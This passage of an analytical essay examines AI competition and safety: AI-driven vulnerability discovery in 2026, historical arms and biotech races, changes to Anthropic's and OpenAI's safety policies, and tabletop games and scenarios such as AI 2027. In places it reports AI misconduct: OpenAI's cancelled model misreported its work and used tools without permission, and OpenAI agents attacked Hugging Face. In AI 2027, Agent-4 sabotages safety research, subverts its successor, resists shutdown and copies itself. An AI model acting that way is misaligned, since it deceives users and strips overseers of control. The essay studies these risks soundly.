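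- **Speed creates danger.** If doubling the speed of growth raises the annual risk from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the benefit disappears. Some risks also belong to a step and not to the years spent waiting. If deploying the first superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk, getting there sooner doesn't reduce it.
- **Nobody chooses for everyone.** The model has a planner who decides how much society should spend on safety, whereas competing developers may get richer without buying enough protection.

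The argument is therefore a good reason not to slow all technology down, but it does little to justify speeding up AI. Growth from better medicine or cheaper energy can pay for safety without adding much danger, whereas growth from more powerful AI may create the danger that the safety spending is meant to reduce. Someone could accept the model and still want to slow particular technologies.

### Software flaws in 2026

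Software security is one field where people have counted both attacks and repairs. AI models have become very good at finding flaws that let attackers break into programs. On one academic test, they found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). This ability is dual-use because whoever finds a flaw can either repair it or exploit it.

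Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and software projects use its Mythos model to look for flaws. It also used its models to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. It lists the flaws found in open-source software in a public ledger.

The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the counts:

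| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Only about 4 per cent of the reported flaws were marked as fixed. This is evidence that AI had made discovery much faster than repair, at least for these projects, but the figure understates the repairs. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws that maintainers had released fixes for. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the larger figure includes fixes that the ledger doesn't mark as "fixed". He also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone, and Anthropic has its own interest in the larger number. Even 629 is only 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic says it has reported.

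Many of the reports were also recent. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since early September, which gave maintainers less than two months to deal with most of them. But the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in that time.

Not all of the 4,866 unfixed reports describe a flaw an attacker could use. Anthropic sent many findings to maintainers without an outside check, and some were wrong. Of 34 reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Maintainers still have to read every mistaken report, which leaves less time for real flaws.

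People do most of this checking. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376, and Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck. AI may not be ready to take over the repairs either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two 2026 models to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. They often blocked one route of attack and left others open. Six difficult cases can't show how well AI repairs ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better.

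The ledger also leaves out what companies repair in their own products, where they have paid engineers and control the code. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October 2026, up from about 100 a month previously. So AI can speed up repair a great deal when someone has the staff to use it. The 217 fixes mostly reflect how overstretched open-source maintainers are, and are weak evidence of whether defenders everywhere are losing.

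#### What the attack figures show

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 new security flaws had received official identifiers in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that researchers found most of them with AI's help. Yet the share that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4 per cent, or 1,363 flaws according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

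If the total number of flaws doubled and the share exploited stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. Other counts differ on the size of the increase. Hinton reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent from a year earlier, while published flaws rose by 105 per cent. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100 per cent.

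The percentage of published software flaws that attackers exploit is also doubtful. The published total has grown partly because more organizations can now issue identifiers, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws, never calculates this percentage. Attackers may not yet have used flaws published in the last few months, and lists of exploited flaws include only attacks that somebody noticed. These lists also count a flaw once, whether attackers used it against one small website or a thousand hospitals.

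In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as for flaws in general. This is evidence against the prediction that a surge in AI discoveries would quickly cause an equally large surge in attacks through those flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. That is plausible, but the count covers only flaws that defenders knew about, so a flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret won't appear in it until someone discovers the attack.

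Defenders also seem to have less time. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall could reflect the large number of new flaws, since more of the flaws available to attackers are now recent. The ratings firm Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If both figures are roughly right, attackers often exploit flaws before they are patched.

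Publishing a flaw can help attackers. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that, when someone had published a working demonstration of an attack, 88 per cent of attacks began within 48 hours of its release. A patch that users haven't installed is then little protection. Unpatched flaws have become the main way into computer systems, according to a Verizon report that Le Monde Informatique's *Les failles non corrigées deviennent le principal vecteur d'attaque* summarizes.

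Software should be one of the easier areas in which to put protection in place first. Copying a patch costs almost nothing, and Anthropic gave defenders early access to the tool. A similar head start in biology would probably achieve less, because a vaccine must be manufactured as well as designed, and people must be willing to take it.

The danger in software may also be temporary. Hinton reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, a unit that studies security threats, expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has checked the world's old code. Developers could then check new code before releasing it, and defenders might keep their advantage. The timing depends on how quickly maintainers repair the old flaws and users install the patches. Paying for more maintainers may therefore do more good now than finding another 10,000 flaws.

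## What past and present races show about cutting safeguards

The software figures show that flaws can be found faster than they are fixed, but not that competition made anyone careless. A case supports that stronger claim only if there was a real race, somebody weakened a safeguard, and they did so because of the race. Many well-known examples fail at least one of these tests.

| Case | Was there a race? | Did anyone weaken a safeguard? | Was competition the cause? |
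|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb, 1945** | Not with Germany by then | Yes, at the first test | Partly, through rivalry with the Soviet Union |
| **"Missile gap", 1957–61** | Much less than Americans thought | Yes, by flying armed bombers | Largely, through a false belief |
| **Soviet bioweapons after 1972** | No, the United States had stopped | Yes, by breaking a treaty | Unclear |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974–78** | Yes, between scientists | Rarely | Probably, in one known case |
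| **Anthropic's safety policy, 2026** | Yes | It weakened a promise | Partly, by its own account |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026** | Yes | No, OpenAI cancelled the release | – |

### The atomic bomb after Germany's defeat

The Manhattan Project was meant to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, but Germany had decided against an all-out effort in 1942. In late 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little German physicists had achieved, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. Work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, continued at full speed.

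The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb to beat. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls that scientific curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues stayed. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers.

The US Army tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, the day before the Potsdam conference with Stalin opened. President Truman wanted the result in time for the talks, so the organizers kept to the date although their chief meteorologist expected thunderstorms, which could have brought fallout down on people nearby. Rivalry with the Soviet Union weakened a safeguard in this case, but the rivalry was diplomatic, as the Soviets were still years away from a bomb.

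Rotblat's account suggests that a project begun as a race can continue after the race ends, because by then the people involved have other reasons to go on. People can also be careless when there is no race. In May 1946, with the war over and no other country close to a bomb, the Los Alamos physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around a plutonium core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died of radiation sickness nine days later.

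### The missile gap

The American rush to build missiles in the late 1950s is a clearer case, because the Soviet lead that prompted it was mostly imaginary. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, conceded in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

The fear behind the missile build-up also led the United States to cut safety. Around 1960 the US Air Force began keeping bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air so that a surprise missile attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina with two bombs aboard. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented a major explosion. Satellite photographs had largely disproved the feared missile gap by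 the end of that year, but the flights continued until 1968, when another bomber crashed in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice.

Belfield and Ruhl (2022) argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* that mistaken fears of this kind led the United States to rush military technologies it didn't necessarily need. They borrow the term *suboptimal arming* from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a build-up that poorly matches the dangers a state actually faces.

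Other scholars doubt that the superpowers were reacting to each other in this way. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1970s that the United States did not start an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Colin Gray, who traced arms competition to considerations particular to each country. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, cites a classified study from the late 1960s whose researchers worried that the "action-reaction" model was distorting American policy.

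This criticism applies better to the whole Cold War than to the missile gap. Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s were often too low, so fear of a rival can't explain everything the United States built, but that fear does explain why the Air Force kept armed bombers in the air. The case supports the claim that a race can erode safety, though it also shows that one side can create most of the race by itself.

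### The Soviet bioweapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the Soviet programme.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed the United States was cheating too, until he toured American sites in 1991 and found no weapons work. The Americans may have encouraged the mistake. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff describes an FBI operation that used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme.

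In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air, and at least 66 people died. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machines without replacing it. That was an ordinary industrial lapse, but officials made the accident worse by concealing the cause and blaming contaminated meat.

It is hard to say how much competition contributed to this. Soviet leaders may have expanded the programme because they thought they were behind, because they saw a chance to get ahead, or because the military and ambitious scientists wanted the money. The case does show the danger of an agreement that nobody can check. The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could cheat without much risk of exposure, and the United States couldn't easily prove its own compliance.

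The American decision to give up biological weapons also complicates the argument that restraint gives careless rivals the lead. The Soviet Union did get far ahead in these weapons, but the United States lost little military power by stopping, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that thought the same technology would decide every future war could not have stopped with so little loss.

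### The limits on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous bacterium. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance. Scientists appear to have complied, even though discoveries in the field were likely to win Nobel Prizes.

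About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match the precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into formal guidelines in 1976.

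This is the best historical evidence against the claim that competitors always sacrifice safety. The scientists were in a real race and slowed down anyway. But they had advantages that AI developers lack. Only a modest number of laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants that a funder could withdraw, and nobody lost a market or a war because of the delay.

The rules came under strain as the potential rewards grew. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco were competing with Harvard to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. They used a *plasmid*, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before the NIH had certified it. They blamed confusion over its status, destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The system mostly worked despite this breach. Most of the feared hazards never appeared,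 and the NIH later relaxed the guidelines.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Among AI companies, Anthropic provides the clearest evidence that competition erodes safety commitments. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

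In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic changed the rule in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledges had not yet arisen.

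The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
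- **Every rival is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will at least match their overall precautions, and will delay until it does.
- **One rival finds a better precaution.** If Anthropic could adopt the same measure at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a pause when a careless rival is close behind. The basic race model predicts the most danger in that situation, and a binding promise would be most useful there. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

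Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) blames a combination of three problems. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards required at the highest levels would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Even a company with no competitors would have had unclear tests and safeguards that it couldn't build by itself.

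The company was more direct about competition elsewhere. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company, in a statement, blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The policy alone doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, promised a public risk report every three to six months, and now requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. But it gave up a promise about the future, and such promises matter mainly because they bind a company when keeping them is hard. Giving it up also reduced trust, which makes later agreements harder. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI,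 reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any such promise from an AI company.

The original policy also shows that competition can spread safeguards as well as weaken them. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since required frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Rivals copied one another's safeguards when doing so took little sacrifice, but it is less clear whether they will copy one that requires a large sacrifice.

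Under the February policy, a model is "highly capable" if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. By then, OpenAI's and Google's best models were close to Anthropic's, so Anthropic would have found it hard to claim the clear lead that would commit it to delay.

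### A clause for careless rivals

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors' actions before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

The full clause is more careful than the line critics quoted. As AiNews notes, OpenAI promised to "rigorously confirm" that the situation had changed before making any adjustment. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so outsiders should be able to tell if it ever uses the clause.

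A conditional promise can make a race safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep to a safe pace because each knows the other will race if it speeds up. An unconditional promise would remove that threat. But a conditional promise works only if a rival knows about OpenAI's clause, cares how OpenAI would respond, and can show that its own safeguards are good.

The last condition is a serious problem, because each company sees its own precautions better than anyone else's. Suppose that two companies both have safeguards that score 80 on some scale, each underestimates the other's by 10, and each is content to stay 5 above what it sees. Each sees 70 and drops to 75. Next time, each sees 65 and drops to 70. At every step, both would believe that they were the more careful one. Independent reviews of safeguards would help.

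### A cancelled release and a training pause

OpenAI also provides some of the best evidence that competition doesn't always win out over safety. In the summer of 2026, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026) reports that the company then paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

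OpenAI dropped the release of a new AI model over safety concerns, which Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls a rare decision for a major developer. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks unaided, but Zeff reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

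The three tests give a mixed result. The race was real, and OpenAI kept its safeguard. But paying customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or uses their accounts without asking, so a company might cancel such a product for purely commercial reasons. The cost was also limited, because OpenAI already had a strong model on sale. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

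GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the model, added stronger safeguards and then released it. Whether this looks like caution or a way to keep selling depends on whether one thinks the safeguards are adequate.

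The training pause is better evidence of restraint, because it held back the company's most advanced work. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the pause came after a public disaster. TechSpot reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in the Senate about a week earlier against companies that failed to slow down. The pause is therefore evidence that a company can slow down alone after a disaster and under political pressure, but weaker evidence that it would do so before anything had gone wrong.

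### Why companies can't simply agree

If each company would slow down provided the others did, they could agree to slow down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September 2026. Days later, he publicly supported "pacing" AI development and accepted that it would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other industry leaders also called for slower development. This support for slowing AI led to an antitrust suit the same month.

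Antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to give customers less. A joint limit on the pace of AI development looks much like such an agreement, whatever the motive. American courts have also been unsympathetic to the defence that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

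Some forms of cooperation are still legal. Companies may generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, and several executives voicing the same opinion isn't in itself an agreement. Shared testing methods are also easier to defend than a shared limit on how fast companies move, but the race models suggest that the limit is often what matters. Exempting safety agreements from antitrust law would also be risky, since companies could use a broad exemption to raise prices or shut out newcomers in the name of safety.

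Even with legal permission, the companies would have to define what they were agreeing to. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold of capability. It suggested measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, and said the first check should cover how well people can monitor a model. But it did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check. Competitors are most likely to disagree on these details, because any particular line will fall closer to one company's next model than to another's.

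### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some researchers think that people who warn about a race may be helping to start it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that the language of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation look like weakness and careful debate look like delay. If governments then act on it, a real race follows. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American claims that China was racing to build superintelligence went well beyond the evidence and could be self-fulfilling.

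The missile gap is good evidence that false claims about a rival's weapons can fuel a race. The bioweapons case is another example, if Garthoff is right that false American reports encouraged the Soviet programme. But both cases involved claims about secret weapons that the other side couldn't check. AI companies publish many of their results, and their rivalry would be obvious even if nobody used the word "race".

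The usual objection to stopping is that a careful developer who stops hands the lead to a less careful one. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Leopold Aschenbrenner applies the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that if the United States is two years ahead, it can spend some of that time on safety, but a two-month lead leaves no time for caution.

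This reply is right that a lead can give a developer more time, but the developer has to choose to use it. In 1961 the United States discovered that it was well ahead in missiles and kept building them. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead is a rare attempt to commit to using that time, though the promise applies only while the lead lasts. The argument is also suspiciously convenient, because any company can use it and will find it easy to believe, even though at most one company can be the most careful.

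The effect of the rhetoric depends on how much a country loses by coming second. In a trust dilemma, a speech that convinces one government that the other is racing can start a race, and a credible assurance can prevent one. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race whatever anyone says. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning therefore matters most if AI gives the winner a large but not overwhelming advantage.

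Belfield and Ruhl call vigilance about rivals critical, but want officials to examine claims of a race dispassionately before acting on them. Officials could do this in 1961 because a satellite could photograph missile sites. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the images can't show what a developer is training or how carefully it tests the result. A rival would have to let inspectors in to check that.

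## Research scenarios and simulation games about an AI race

No government has yet faced a rival about to deploy an AI system able to defeat any army. Past races give only hints of how officials would behave, and formal models leave out much of what could affect their decisions, such as spies, elections and leaks to the press. Researchers have tried to include these details by writing scenarios and running *tabletop exercises*, guided simulations in which participants play decision-makers during a crisis.

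### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

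Most games have 8 to 12 players, who form at least four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn represents two years. In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on others. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Each team also has scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which help determine whether a bribe, a blockade or a hack succeeds.

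New AI capabilities bring advantages but also "concerns", such as misinformation, which players can spend actions to reduce. The tree also includes safety technologies, but researching them leaves a company with less capacity to reach transformative AI first. When a team deploys its system, a dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe, even if the team has been careful.

As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the central choice is whether to give up speed for safety, but here the players can also bargain, lie, steal and go to war.

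### What the facilitators saw

When companies made all their research public, a race between them almost always followed. Companies working toward transformative AI tended to ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to pay for it, and they spent a lot of time telling those governments how important safety was.

Several teams often deployed systems on the final turn. A separate roll decided whether each system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to make the game end badly. If two systems each have an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 64 per cent. The original race model leaves out this danger.

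It also has no way for a losing team to attack. In quite a few games, the losing side launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader from deploying. Theft was even more common, and players who neglected security could lose their whole advantage near the end. In about a third of the most recent games, computer chips were the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, but disrupting the chip supply tended to slow AI development without stopping it.

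In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each of these teams in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one with a lot of research capacity cheated.

No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some groups did pause earlier, before the most advanced systems were within reach, and those games often ended better. This pattern fits Han and colleagues' finding that developers have more reason to skimp on safety when the prize is close, but the games are not independent confirmation of it.

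### How they reached these conclusions

The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17 of the 43. A fourth author, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator their own forms as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions, and the three facilitators sorted the answers into groups together.

The findings are therefore the considered impressions of three people, who also designed the game and shared lessons with each other while running it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this. They seldom give exact counts, so an event they call "common" might have happened in ten games or in thirty.

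Some of the patterns also come from the rules, which the designers set up so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Players were free to act early and mostly didn't, which is mildly informative. But the game can't show that real companies would outpace real governments, because the designers assumed it.

The results about China are even weaker. Players representing the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those representing the American one, and the facilitators say they grew more accepting of China "winning" a race. But most players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones, so their choices are evidence only of how they imagine the Chinese government would act.

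Some of the late cheating may occur because players know when the game will end. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain each other by threatening to race, but on the last turn of a game there is no time left to carry out that threat. A real race might also have something like a last turn if the first superintelligence settled everything, but a game with a fixed end assumes this feature, which makes cooperation fail, from the start.

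### The mechanism in *AI 2027*

A written scenario can follow one chain of events in far more detail than a game that lasts an afternoon. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project. Its writers ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing it. Lifland explains in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like.

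The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve than they would if humans did the research without AI.

| Date in the story | Most advanced system | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
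| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by September the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. Two months is still a huge research lead because OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress at 50 times the normal speed. It could make over eight years' worth of ordinary progress in that time, if it didn't run into other limits first. So both OpenBrain and the White House see even a short pause as a serious sacrifice.

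Meanwhile, OpenBrain is losing control of its systems. It trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. The company also rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of questions it can't tell honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to keep doing AI research and gain influence, and it treats its developers' rules as an annoying constraint. It doesn't need to escape, because OpenBrain already trusts it to design its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

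Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, as though it had been using part of its intelligence to sabotage that work. Tools that search Agent-4's internal activity for signs of deception also raise alarms, though they are known to give false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but none of the evidence is conclusive.

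In October, after someone leaks the team's concerns to the *New York Times*, company leaders and government officials form a joint Oversight Committee. It has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 or continue at almost full speed with more safety training and monitoring. The scenario has a separate ending for each choice. In the "race" ending, the committee continues, and a misaligned superintelligence eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops using Agent-4, and humans stay in control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, describes this ending as a world in which a few dozen technology magnates and senior American officials hold most of the power.

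The committee's choice is harder than the one in the basic race model, where everyone knows how likely a disaster is. It also depends on what DeepCent would do. If DeepCent would deploy an equally dangerous system two months later, stopping Agent-4 would gain only two months, unless OpenBrain used them to build something safer or the two governments reached an agreement. The strongest case for continuing assumes that DeepCent won't stop and that an American system would be safer, but the evidence about Agent-4 undermines the second assumption.

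### Which details matter

Some plot details, such as whether the leak goes to a newspaper or to Congress, hardly affect the ending, but others are essential. For example, the AI systems in the story stop reasoning in written English and start using long lists of numbers that people can't read. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the systems had kept reasoning mostly in honest, readable English, people would have noticed misalignment much more easily and the story would have been more optimistic.

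Another important assumption is that OpenBrain is well ahead of its American competitors. In a follow-up from early 2026, which its writer developed with the same team, two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. The follow-up also supposes that Agent-4 would resist being shut down. Agent-4 helps Chinese hackers steal it, spreads copies of itself online, and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it.

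In *AI 2027*, rivalry gives people a reason to ignore warnings about a dangerous system. In the follow-up, it also gives that system allies, so a shutdown in one country isn't enough. But closer competition also helps, because one of the rival companies has built a more trustworthy AI that can help test Agent-4 and later negotiate with it. The AI systems finally agree to leave humans the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, so even in this relatively peaceful ending, humanity permanently loses most of what it might have achieved.

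### What the authors have revised

The title of AI 2027 refers to the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of superintelligence when they published the scenario in April 2025. Their median dates, which they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid AI-driven progress had already moved to 2028.

Their estimates have since moved in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75 per cent. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

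The largest change came in November 2026, after METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Many people are sceptical, and Mowshowitz (2026) devotes a section of *Quickly, There's No Time* to them.

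These checks are commendable, since few scenario writers make predictions precise enough to grade. But they mostly test how fast AI improves, not whether a committee would keep using a system it had reason to distrust. The closest real case is OpenAI's decision to pause its frontier training in 2026 after its agents attacked another company, which suggests that warnings can stop a developer. In the story, however, the committee has to decide before the attack happens, the evidence is ambiguous, and stopping might mean losing to China.

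The AI Futures Project presents its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The committee in *AI 2027* had no such agreement. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so that outsiders can check their work.

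### Futures without a catastrophe

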